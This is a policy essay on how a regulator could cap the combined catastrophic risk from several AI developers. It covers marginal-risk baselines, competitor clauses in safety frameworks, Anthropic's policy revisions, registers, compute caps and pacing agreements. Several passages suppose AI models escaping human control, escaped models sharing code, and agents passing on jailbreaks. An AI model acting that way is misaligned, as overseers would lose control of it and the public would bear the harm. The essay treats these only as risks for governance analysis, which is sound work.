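A similar change could affect public debate. Jones and colleagues point out that many copies of a model could dominate a social media platform even though one copy might have little effect. If several companies' models were on the platform, AI systems could write most of the posts without any one company having a large share. There is less direct evidence for such slow effects than for combined misuse or common suppliers, and estimates of their risk would rest mostly on judgement.

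### Assumptions about other companies' systems

A developer could cover part of this risk in its safety case by stating its assumptions about systems it doesn't control. For example, it might name the freely available models it has tested its own model with, or assume that other companies' agents could not pass on a jailbreak. It could also list the contractors and cloud providers it relies on, and say who would take over if the system failed. For each assumption, the developer would need to give evidence and say which events would lead it to reopen the safety case, such as a competitor's release or a report from a contractor.

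Such assumptions can decide whether a system meets its limit. Suppose a model has a 0.05% risk of causing a catastrophe in its three-month window if nobody releases a weaker model that criminals could usefully combine with it. If somebody does, the risk rises to 2%. To keep the overall risk below a limit of 0.1%, the developer must be at least 97.4% sure that no such release will happen during those three months. Several companies release new models every few months, and others publish their models' weights, so the developer could rarely justify that much confidence.

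A developer can test a competitor's public model, but this takes time. For the experiment with social media posts, Jones and colleagues needed days to test one commercial model because of limits on how fast they could use it. It is much harder to check a model that a competitor is still developing or uses only internally, because the developer doesn't know what the model can do, which safeguards protect it, or when the competitor will release it.

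Contractors may be unable or unwilling to fill the gap. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reported on 7 August 2026 that Irregular declined to say whether the problem had affected clients other than Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Irregular had already told Google about its incidents by then. Google made sure that the three affected companies knew, but it thought it didn't need to disclose breaches that had caused no damage, so the public learned of them only in September. A competitor that relied on published reports in August would have underestimated how widespread the problem was.

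Two companies may even rely on each other without knowing it. Suppose one company assumes that other companies' agents will filter out harmful instructions before passing them on, while another assumes that any agent receiving instructions will check them. If neither company's agents check instructions, both assumptions are false. Each company could test its own agents thoroughly and still miss this. The minister could notice the contradiction by reading both safety cases, but the companies normally see only their own.

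A developer can avoid some of these problems by assuming the worst about everyone else. It could treat every incoming message as hostile, test its model alongside the most capable freely available ones, and have its own staff confirm that a contractor's test machines are offline. Its safety case would then depend less on competitors' promises, but the developer would still have to guess which models will appear during the window. Even a very cautious developer cannot stop other companies' tools from gradually replacing the people it relies on to take over.

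## What happens when companies measure risk against their competitors?

A developer can also use its competitors' systems to justify accepting more risk. If a rival already sells a model that could help a terrorist, the developer may argue that releasing a similar model would add little danger. It would then count only its marginal risk, which is the risk with its system minus the risk in some baseline situation without it. If all five of the minister's companies use one another as the baseline, each can report a marginal risk near zero while the total rises above her 1% limit.

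### Choosing a baseline

Marginal risk is often a sensible measure. Criminals carried out cyberattacks long before they had AI, so an AI company shouldn't be held responsible for all of them. Koessler and colleagues usually prefer marginal risk for existing dangers that AI makes worse, but not for new ones such as AI systems escaping human control. Marginal risk is also easier to measure. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (2025), Williams, Dreksler and colleagues point out that catastrophes are too rare to provide much evidence about absolute risk, but testers can compare two models directly. They work at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit research organisation in London.

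The result depends on the baseline. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophic biological attack depends on the best tool an attacker can get. If a company released its new model, the chance would be 0.25%. The minister rejects any model that raises the chance by more than 0.1 percentage points.

| Baseline | Chance of an attack in the baseline | Increase from the new model | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
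| No AI | 0.10% | 0.15 points | Reject |
| The best model of 2023 | 0.12% | 0.13 points | Reject |
| The company's previous model | 0.18% | 0.07 points | Approve |
| A competitor's current model | 0.24% | 0.01 points | Approve |

The public would face the same 0.25% risk in every row. The table gives the increase in percentage points because, as Koessler and colleagues explain, a relative increase means little on its own. A 5% rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths.

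Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, distinguish two kinds of baseline. A "pre-AI" baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for example by assuming that people have only the technology of 2023. A "post-AI" baseline includes the most dangerous models already available, so it rises whenever somebody releases a more dangerous one. They found that developers' policies don't consistently specify which kind they use.

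Some capability thresholds have a fixed baseline. OpenAI asks whether a model would help novices create known biological or chemical threats more than the tools available in 2021 would. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives an example of a baseline for new kinds of weapon, which is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Under these definitions, a model doesn't count as less dangerous because a rival has released a similar one. But a company can use a fixed baseline to decide whether a model is dangerous and still consider its competitors when choosing the model's safeguards.

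*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) proposes basing the checks for models with public weights on how they compare with the best closed models. Models that surpass the best closed models would need the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, while models well below them would need only simplified checks, which would save effort. However, the best closed models keep improving, so a model that needed an audit in January might qualify for simplified checks by December, even though it would be just as useful to a terrorist.

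### Competitor clauses in safety frameworks

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred in their frameworks, explicitly or implicitly, to marginal risk relative to competitors' models.

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. Anthropic widened this exception in October 2024. Under the May 2025 version, it could lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent measures and in a way that seriously endangered the world. It reasoned that its own addition to the risk would then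 be small. It promised that if it used the exception, it would acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

OpenAI added its exception in April 2025. Before lowering its safeguards, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that another developer has a model with dangerous capabilities and no comparable safeguards. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support its claim that they are more protective.

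OpenAI's conditions are stricter than Anthropic's, which let Anthropic act on a forecast of what a rival was about to do and didn't require it to remain safer than the rival. But staying slightly safer than a careless competitor is a weak requirement. Suppose OpenAI blocked 99% of dangerous requests and a rival blocked 50%. OpenAI could then block only 51% and still be safer than the rival, although 49 times as many dangerous requests would get through. Only the condition about overall risk could prevent this.

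OpenAI has since written its Frontier Governance Framework to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. Its rule on safeguards makes no exception based on competitors. If the remaining risk from a model exceeds acceptable levels, OpenAI does not deploy it until further measures have reduced the risk enough. However, the company also still uses its older Preparedness Framework, where it introduced the exception.

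In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of certain protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It removed that sentence in September but kept the option of lowering its security if a model is not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security.

Meta counts a model as reaching its "critical" threshold only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that model. This test has the same gap as Clymer and colleagues' definition of a cause, because if either of two models could enable the same catastrophe, neither would reach the threshold. Microsoft and Amazon compare their models with tools that are already available, and Microsoft includes models with public weights among those tools.

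Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. European transport regulation instead uses comparison to keep safety from falling, by requiring a new system to be at least as safe overall as the existing state of the art. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI appears to let companies compare their security measures with those of open models. It is less clear whether they may do the same for measures against other dangers.

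### What a company would have to establish

Before lowering its safeguards on these grounds, a company would have to establish that the competitor's model had passed a capability threshold and lacked equivalent safeguards, and that matching it would not meaningfully increase the total risk. Williams and colleagues found that none of the frameworks explained how a company would do this.

Companies struggle to determine how much risk even their own models pose. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter safeguards while still determining whether the model had passed the threshold that required them. It would know less about a rival's model, because published test results may be incomplete or exaggerated and the two companies' tests may not be comparable.

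Safeguards are also hard to judge from outside, because companies keep some of them secret and others take effect before deployment. A company that overestimates a rival's capabilities or underestimates its safeguards may mistakenly lower its own protections. Competitive pressure encourages both errors. Even a company that was 80% sure of each of the three claims would have only about a 51% chance of being right about all three, if its errors were independent.

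The third claim depends on the kind of harm. For deliberate misuse, Williams and colleagues name three conditions under which the total risk would stay the same if two models had equal capabilities:

- Attackers know about the competitor's less protected model.
- They can switch to it easily.
- They gain nothing by using both models together.

They consider the first two questionable and the third unlikely, partly because of the experiments in which pairs of models did harmful tasks that neither did well alone. To see why the first two matter, suppose ten groups want to build a biological weapon. All ten use a famous company's model, which refuses to help, and only three know about a rival model with weaker safeguards and can run it. If the famous company lowers its safeguards to match, the number of groups with a model that will help them rises from three to ten.

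The number of accidents depends on how many people use a model. Some models may worsen users' mental health or give them bad medical advice. If a company with 400 million users copies the weak protections of a rival with 20 million, 21 times as many people are exposed to a poorly protected model. The rival's behaviour does not reduce the harm to the company's own users.

Loss of control is the clearest case of risks adding up. Williams and colleagues give the example of two models that each have a 1% chance of escaping human control. Adding the second model could double the total probability of loss of control to about 2%. The total could exceed 2%, because escaped models might exchange code or reinforce each other's harmful behaviour.

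### One defector or many small steps

When companies measure their risk against their competitors', standards can fall suddenly. Suppose each of the minister's five companies runs a 0.2% risk, and one abandons its safeguards and raises its risk to 1%. If the other four keep their standards, the total is at most 1.8%. If they all raise their risk to 1% too, the total can reach 5%. Williams and colleagues call this a race to the bottom, in which the least responsible company sets the standard for the industry.

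Koessler and colleagues warn against letting companies measure their risk against the risk they expect from competitors' future systems. Each company might then behave recklessly partly because it expected the others to, so the race could happen even if no company defects.

Standards can also fall gradually. In the example of biological attacks, suppose the minister always uses the latest competing model as the baseline and still allows an increase of up to 0.1 percentage points. She would approve ten successive models that each added 0.09 points, and the yearly chance of an attack would rise from 0.25% to 1.15%. If she had permanently kept the best model of 2023 as the baseline, she would have rejected any model that raised the chance above 0.22%.

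The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI developers, has also warned of this "risk creep", according to Williams and colleagues. They compare it to a frog failing to notice that its water is heating up. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* adds that absolute risk across the industry can increase undetected, and that developers' use of different baselines adds to the confusion.

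The minister could keep a running total by measuring each release against the models that came before it and adding up the increases from a fixed date. But this fails if every company measures its model as if it were the last one released. With five interchangeable models, each company can say that withdrawing its own would change nothing, so the five marginal risks add up to zero however dangerous the models are.

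Courts have faced a similar argument about asbestos. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who spends time at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause mesothelioma, a cancer. Each company could argue that he would have become ill even if it had protected him. In some jurisdictions, courts would still hold every company liable for not protecting him.

AI companies might face the same liability when several models contribute to one person's injury. A company that had recognised a danger and later weakened its safeguards would also struggle to claim that the harm was unforeseeable. Williams and colleagues present this as a plausible legal risk, not a full analysis of the law.

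### When restraint makes little difference

Companies still have a serious argument for measuring risk against their competitors. If a cautious developer stops while its rivals continue, its customers may move to less safe products. The developer may also lose the revenue and access to advanced models that it needs for safety research, and governments may pay less attention to its advice. Anthropic argues that the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace of AI development, which could leave the world less safe than if the cautious developer had continued.

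The argument is particularly strong for protection against theft. If two companies have equally capable models, a thief will probably choose the one with weaker security, so better security at the other company achieves little until its rival improves too. Google DeepMind gives this reason for recommending that the whole industry adopt its security levels.

A forum post, *marginal risk is bs*, rejects measuring risk against competitors as an excuse for building dangerous systems. It compares an AI developer to a laboratory whose virus research is so poorly secured that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, or about 11% a year. If a second laboratory were equally careless, the combined yearly risk would be about 21%, and the first could still nearly halve it by stopping. The comparison fits loss of control well but misuse less well, because a terrorist who can't use one model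 may be able to use another.

According to one argument in the discussion of *marginal risk is bs*, each frontier developer's marginal risk should be no more than three to ten times smaller than the total, because there are only three to ten such developers. This is about right for small, independent risks. If one of the minister's five companies stopped using its 0.2% share, the total would fall from 1% to 0.8%. As noted in a reply, the rule fails when the risks are very high. Suppose three developers each have an independent 80% chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is 99.2%, and if one of them stops, it falls only to 96%. Stopping one developer would achieve little in that case, but such a high total would be a reason to stop all three.

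Another participant objects that people at cautious companies think their work makes a good outcome more likely, and don't rely on their marginal risk being small. This is a better defence, and it implies a condition that the minister could at least try to check. Suppose four rivals run a total risk of 2%, and a cautious fifth company would add 0.3% by continuing. Its presence makes the public safer only if its research, example and influence reduce the rivals' risk by more than 15%. A 10% reduction would bring the total to 2.1%, while a 20% reduction would bring it to 1.9%.

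The required reduction would be smaller if the rivals became more dangerous after the fifth company left, for example because they took over its customers. It would be larger if they slowed down with one fewer competitor, as the race model usually predicts. Nobody has measured these effects well, and the company that wants to continue has a financial interest in the answer.

To justify weakening its safeguards, a company would need more than a good reason to continue. It would also have to show that keeping them would set it back so much that it would lose its influence. Williams and colleagues note that strong safety standards can also benefit a company commercially, because they may attract customers and staff, prepare it for regulation, and protect its reputation after an incident.

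### Anthropic's policy in 2026

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks below acceptable levels. The company dropped this pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that unilateral commitments did not seem to make sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

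Anthropic has revised the policy several times since then. In version 3.4, effective from 8 July 2026, it explains that the overall risk depends on many developers, and that the old policy committed the company to making its own models acceptably safe whatever the others did. It concedes that the situation it fears, where one developer pauses while others keep developing AI quickly without strong safeguards, has not yet arisen.

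The main promises about competitors now apply to "highly capable" models. Anthropic defines these as models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that have probably helped to double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead with a highly capable model | To delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
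| All competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments | To match or exceed their overall risk reduction, delaying if necessary |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| The race is close and at least one competitor is careless | No required delay |

The last row follows from the first two, since neither promise would apply in that situation. A common limit would also matter most there. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, and it clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate. But because pausing would be Anthropic's choice, the minister could not rely on it.

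The policy also restricts the use of marginal risk as an excuse. If Anthropic finds that the industry's absolute risk is high and proceeds partly because its own contribution is relatively small, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors'. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must both approve.

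Anthropic defines this kind of argument as one that takes into account the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Any of its rivals could also call Anthropic's risk unavoidable. If the minister can limit all the companies at once, none of these risks is unavoidable for her.

Anthropic still promises to assess its absolute risk. Every three to six months it publishes a report analysing the risk that remains after safeguards, covering all its public models. This is much more useful to the minister than a comparison with competitors, but she could not tell from a rating such as "low" how much of a 0.2% share Anthropic had used.

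Anthropic now keeps its own plans separate from its recommendations for the whole industry. The recommendations cover four dangers: known chemical and biological weapons, new chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in important roles, and AI that automates research. For each danger, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that their systems will not contribute significantly to a catastrophe.

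A company's own plans can differ considerably from its recommendations for the industry. For models that could replace leading weapons specialists, Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt security roughly at level 4 on the research organisation RAND's scale. Anthropic itself promises protections at least as strong as its current ones, applied to more uses. Its recommendations are meant to keep catastrophic risk "reliably low", but they set no limit on total risk and provide no way to divide such a limit among developers.

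thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that if the recommendations describe what safety requires, then doing less must be insufficient. Anthropic could reply that meeting them alone would not make the industry safe either. Both can be true, since one company's compliance may be necessary for a low total without being enough. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes a rather negative first reaction to the change, but emphasises that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing safeguards.

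Critics also say that Anthropic broke a promise. In the forum discussion *responsible scaling policy v3*, one participant recalls employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy firmly bound the company. The written policy had allowed an exception for competitors since 2024, so it was less binding than those employees apparently suggested. But a rival that was willing to pause alongside Anthropic now has less reason to expect Anthropic to pause.

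Anthropic did slow down on its own later in 2026. On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It also postponed the first stage of training for its next model from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company was moving more than 100 technical employees to work such as alignment, and that Amodei said no specific incident had caused the delay.

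The pause is evidence against the claim that any restraint would do a leading company too much harm. Amodei described the delays as costly, but Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. However, it was an unusually easy time to be cautious. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic had just raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public, and that its smaller research projects continued during the pause.

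One company's six-week delay is also little evidence of the total risk, which depends on what its competitors did in the meantime. If they used the time to catch up, Anthropic might feel more pressure to hurry in January. UA.News reports that Amodei was willing to extend the delay if security had not improved enough by then, but thought only legislation could make the whole industry comply.

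## Who could set and enforce an industry-wide limit?

The minister has no law to copy. The European and American rules adopted by December 2026 apply to one model or one company at a time, and none appears to limit combined risk. Some of the powers she would need exist, but different bodies hold them. Several AI companies have called for slower development, which would limit the total risk indirectly and might be easier to enforce than a direct limit.

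### What the current rules bind

The EU AI Act comes closest to giving one authority power over the whole industry. Article 55 requires the provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk to assess and reduce the risks the model may create across the EU. The European Commission publishes a list of such models and, under Article 93, can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall one. It can fine a provider that refuses. But the Act does not set an acceptable probability of catastrophe, either for one model or for all models together.

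Companies can sign the Act's Code of Practice to help show that they comply. The Code has each company set its own criteria for accepting risk. OpenAI, for example, writes a justification for each model, explaining why the risks are acceptable and what could make that judgement out of date. OpenAI's criteria use capability tiers, without probabilities, and don't add up risk across models.

California's SB 53 requires each large developer to publish a safety framework and send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of certain assessments of catastrophic risk, according to CalMatters. An analysis for the California Assembly shows that the bill defined this risk by the harm one developer's frontier model might contribute to, such as the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. Several companies could therefore each obey the law while the total risk from their models kept rising.

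The California legislature seems to have known that the law was incomplete. Its findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), mention "collective safety" and acknowledge that smaller companies' models may one day need further legislation. Enforcement is also weak, according to the advocacy group ARI, which expects the state to depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions (*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*, 2025).

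New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like California's law, it requires developers to publish safety frameworks and evaluations of their models, as Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, lists both laws and Illinois's SB 315 as measures that OpenAI has supported. Lehane hopes that states will converge on common safeguards that Congress can later adopt.

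Lehane describes California's SB 813, which passed the legislature in 2026, as a process for designating independent organisations that are qualified to assess AI risks. This would help the minister find competent evaluators, but it wouldn't establish how much risk all the companies together may impose. Nothing in these companies' accounts of the New York, Illinois and California measures suggests a limit on the total risk.

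The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI each agreed to four layers of oversight: internal controls, a team to check them, an independent outside evaluator and a board committee to oversee the work (wording in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). The companies will also meet to develop common standards.

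All four layers are within a single company. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord creates no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Six evaluators could therefore each give a favourable report without anyone adding up the remaining risks.

### What a limit on the total would require

The minister would first have to choose a common unit of risk. Suppose one company reports a 0.1% risk every three months of an incident that kills more than 50 people, and another reports a 0.02% risk per year of an event that kills at least 1,000. If one in 20 of the smaller incidents grows into the larger event, both companies have about a 0.2% chance of causing the larger event over ten years. The first company's figure looks much worse only because it measures a different harm over a different period.

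Estimates in the same unit may still differ because evaluators use different methods. The minister could ask all of them to assess the same reference model every year. If one put the model's risk at 0.01% and another at 0.03%, she would know that their estimates for other models might differ by a similar factor. She wouldn't know which evaluator was right, but companies would find it harder to benefit from choosing a lenient one.

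Next, she would need a register that records each system's estimated risk, the suppliers it depends on, and any models whose weights are public. Suppose the register shows 0.6% for systems on companies' own servers, 0.15% for models with public weights, and 0.1% for dangers that arise between systems. The total is 0.85%, which leaves 0.15 percentage points under her limit of 1%.

Suppose a contractor used by four companies finds that its supposedly isolated test machines were online. If the evaluators raise their estimate for each company by 0.1 percentage points, the total rises to 1.25%, even though nobody has released a new system. The minister can find the affected entries at once, whereas each company would see only its own increase.

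Such a register would contain trade secrets and details of safeguards that criminals could use to get around them. The minister could publish the total and each company's share while keeping the evidence confidential. Outsiders would then struggle to check her figures, so a second authority should have access to the full register. Secret military systems would be harder to include because a defence ministry might refuse to describe them even to others in government.

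The regulator would also need the power to refuse or recall a system. Most safety laws let a regulator act against a dangerous product. Under a limit on total risk, the regulator might have to refuse a model that is no more dangerous than those already in use, because those models account for all the risk the limit allows.

Pending American bills would not clearly give her that power. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft under which the Department of Commerce could ask a federal judge to halt a model. The harm would have to be foreseeable and imminent, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cost over $1 billion, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from control. A model that only raised total risk from 0.95% to 1.05% might not meet that test.

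A separate bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after certain incidents. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, or about $7.3 billion a year, a serious sum even for a company worth $500 billion. But the bill covers only systems that companies offer to others, and it excludes incidents during structured testing. The Hugging Face attack began during a test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered it.

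Senate negotiators have discussed a broader power to block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Their draft would also override state AI laws. If it did so without setting a limit on total risk, states would have less freedom to try one themselves.

Finally, the register needs a rule for newcomers. Anthropic's proposed rules would cover only developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. This spares small companies the cost of compliance, but a start-up below both amounts could release a dangerous model that is not in the register. The minister could require anyone planning a large training run to register, whatever their income, and reserve part of the limit for newcomers.

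| Requirement | Who has part of it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A common unit | California has a legal definition of catastrophic risk | An acceptable probability and a period |
| Comparable estimates | AISI and private evaluators test several companies' models | A common method and a right of access |
| A register | The European Commission lists models, and California receives risk summaries | Figures that someone can add up |
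| Power to refuse or recall | The European Commission | A clear rule for cases where only the total is too high |
| A rule for newcomers | New York requires large developers to register | A reserved share of the limit |

The US government might assemble more of these parts. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order on government review of powerful models before release. An earlier draft allowed 90 days for each review, but the final order allowed only 30, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) explains that the scheme is voluntary and that a new "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of its creation in October.

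### Limits that inspectors can count

The hardest part of this plan is estimating the risk of each system. A government could avoid doing so for every approval by limiting something it can count, such as training runs. If each run leads to a system with the same average risk, the total is at most

number of runs × average risk per run.

With an average risk of 0.005% per run, the minister could allow 200 runs in ten years and keep the total risk within 1%. If the average were 0.05%, she could allow only 20. She would still need a risk estimate to set the cap, but she would make it once for the whole industry, so no company could get permission for an extra run by submitting an optimistic estimate.

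| What the government limits | What inspectors check | How risk could rise within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed developers | The number of companies | Each company builds more systems or more dangerous ones |
| Training compute | Chips and how long they run | Better methods produce a more capable model from the same compute |
| Frontier training runs | The number of runs above a set size | Developers make each run larger or divide it into smaller ones |
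| Pace of development | Scores on common tests | Models gain dangerous abilities that the tests don't measure |
| Total probability of catastrophe | Evidence behind the estimates | The estimates are too low |

A limit on compute is attractive because large training runs need many specialised chips, which governments already try to track. But a fixed limit becomes looser as training methods improve. Suppose the limit is 10²⁷ operations per run, and the compute needed for a given capability halves every year. After three years, a company could build a model that would originally have needed eight times the limit. To keep the maximum capability the same, the government would have to lower the limit to 1.25 × 10²⁶ operations. It would also have to watch more developers, since more of them could afford a run of that size.

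US experience with chip exports suggests that even counting hardware is difficult. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May, but none had shipped by then. The government can count the chips it licenses. But it also investigated Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company, over suspected smuggling, and in November it had to address a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips abroad.

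Limiting the number of licensed developers would be easier to enforce. It might also ease the race, since in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, more competitors usually lead to less safety. But a licence would be extremely valuable, and its holders would have a strong incentive to keep others out. If five companies each held a permanent licence and posed a 0.2% risk, a sixth company that could offer similar products at 0.05% risk could not get a licence, even though replacing one of the five with it would make the public safer.

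The minister could make licences expire and award some of the new ones to the safest applicants. This would weaken the incumbents' position, but it would again require comparing estimated risks. A few licensed companies might also gain great political influence, including over the government that licenses them. A cap on runs would leave more room for new companies if they could obtain some of the permitted runs.

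A countable limit also gives companies less reason to improve safety. A company that halved the risk of each system could release twice as many under a direct limit on probability, but no more under a cap on runs. The best first attempt is probably to combine a countable limit with a safety case for each system, so that a company could use a permitted run only if it met a minimum standard. The government could then revise the cap as risk estimates improved.

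### The 2026 calls for a slower pace

Several proposals from 2026 would limit how fast the most capable models improve. Suppose a capability index rises by 15 points a year and developers agree on a maximum of 5. A dangerous level 30 points away would then arrive in six years instead of two. Governments and researchers would have four more years to prepare, but the public would also be exposed to the models already in use during those years. A slower pace therefore doesn't guarantee that total risk stays below a particular level.

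In an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies ask the US government to support work with other countries on "the technical and governance tools" for setting the speed of automated AI development (quoted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They do not ask anyone to change pace now. They argue that each company and country is under too much competitive pressure to slow down alone.

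Dario Amodei of Anthropic went further in an essay on 12 September. He proposed three steps: independent evaluators inside each company, coordination within the industry, and cooperation between countries. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that the evaluators would have lasting access similar to an employee's, and that he wants to slow development without halting it. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk joined the call the same day.

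Embedded evaluators could help make companies' risk estimates comparable, though they would not limit the total risk by themselves. If one organisation, such as the model-testing group METR, had staff inside several companies, it could compare their safeguards directly and notice when two companies relied on the same contractor or the same doubtful assumption. It would need permission to combine what its staff learned, and the companies might object on confidentiality grounds.

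OpenAI has called for mandatory national rules based on capability. Lehane also wants governments to agree on when development should slow or stop, even if this delays more capable models. He would apply the rules only to the few well-resourced frontier laboratories. According to Business Today, OpenAI argues that international standards could help solve collective action problems, in which each developer would prefer everyone to be careful but gains by being less careful than the rest.

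None of these proposals specifies a maximum pace. *Coordinated pausing*, an older proposal by Alaga and Schuett, has a clearer trigger: a developer would stop certain work whenever its model failed a set of tests for dangerous capabilities. Other developers would learn of the failure and pause similar work, and all of them would resume only after meeting agreed safety conditions. The scheme could be voluntary, contractual or required by law, or a single auditor could test every participant's models. It resembles the common shutdown that reduced the chance of a catastrophe from 23% to 5% in the earlier five-company example, but it applies to development as well as to systems in use.

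With this kind of trigger, nobody has to choose a speed in advance. But it works only if the tests detect the danger in time, and a company might choose its tests badly or delay reporting a failure. The minister would do better to let an independent evaluator run the tests and announce the result to all the developers at once.

### Antitrust law and the fear of a cartel

AI companies that agree to slow development may break the law. The US Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict trade, and the law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could see an agreement to slow down as a restriction on output or innovation. An existing law on joint research gives companies only partial protection.

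Amodei therefore asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for certain conversations about safety. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that this alarmed Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law. Ferguson said companies that seek both new regulation and an antitrust exemption are asking for barriers that would protect them from challengers. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, objects that a few commercially aligned companies should not write the rules under the protection of a waiver.

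Others think the danger is exaggerated or that the companies have hidden motives. Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* reports that David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, called the request a pretext for a cartel. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued that laboratories already have strong reasons to correct their models, because nobody will buy a dangerous product. His argument holds for faults that customers notice, but customers may still buy a model that is useful to them even if it endangers other people.

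Supporters of cooperation disagree about whether it needs an antitrust exemption. According to The Indian Express, Lehane sees no need for a waiver to let OpenAI, Anthropic and Google talk about safety. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that several current and former officials agree. One of them is Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, who says the law does not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety.

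Whether an agreement between AI companies would violate antitrust law depends largely on what they agree to do. In 2014, US authorities said that companies were unlikely to violate antitrust law by sharing information about cyber threats, if the sharing was properly designed. A warning about a new jailbreak would be similar. But Mondaq notes that the 2014 statement doesn't settle whether competitors may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. The companies could ask about a specific plan through the Justice Department's existing review process before they adopt it.

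Clubic quotes two lawyers who disagree about pacing. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and favour competition. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge says economists would look first at whether the agreement reduces output. He thinks the companies should have proposed common safety procedures and treated slower releases as a result of them.

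Cooperation on safety can also hold standards down. For example, European carmakers worked together on technology to reduce emissions, then agreed not to do better than the law required. The European Commission fined them about $1 billion. AI companies would risk similar charges if they agreed not to reduce their risk below their permitted shares.

*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse and proposes a different structure for safety talks. A limit set by law would avoid much of the problem, because companies would be obeying a public rule instead of making a private agreement. Smaller companies and the public could also take part in choosing the limit. However, the largest companies could lobby for rules that only they could afford to meet.

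### Open models and developers abroad

A limit that applies only to the leading companies might lose its effect as others catch up. Lehane expects open models, whose weights anyone can download, to increasingly approach today's frontier, but he wants to exempt most of them from frontier rules because they compete mainly on cost and convenience. That makes sense for weak models, but if an open model reaches a dangerous level of capability, the total should include its risk, whatever its developer's size or business plan.

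A cap on training runs would handle such models better than a limit on use, because it applies before a developer has published the weights, while someone can still prevent the release. It wouldn't stop people from improving models that are already public, which might take only small training runs. The minister would still have to leave room for those models in her total.

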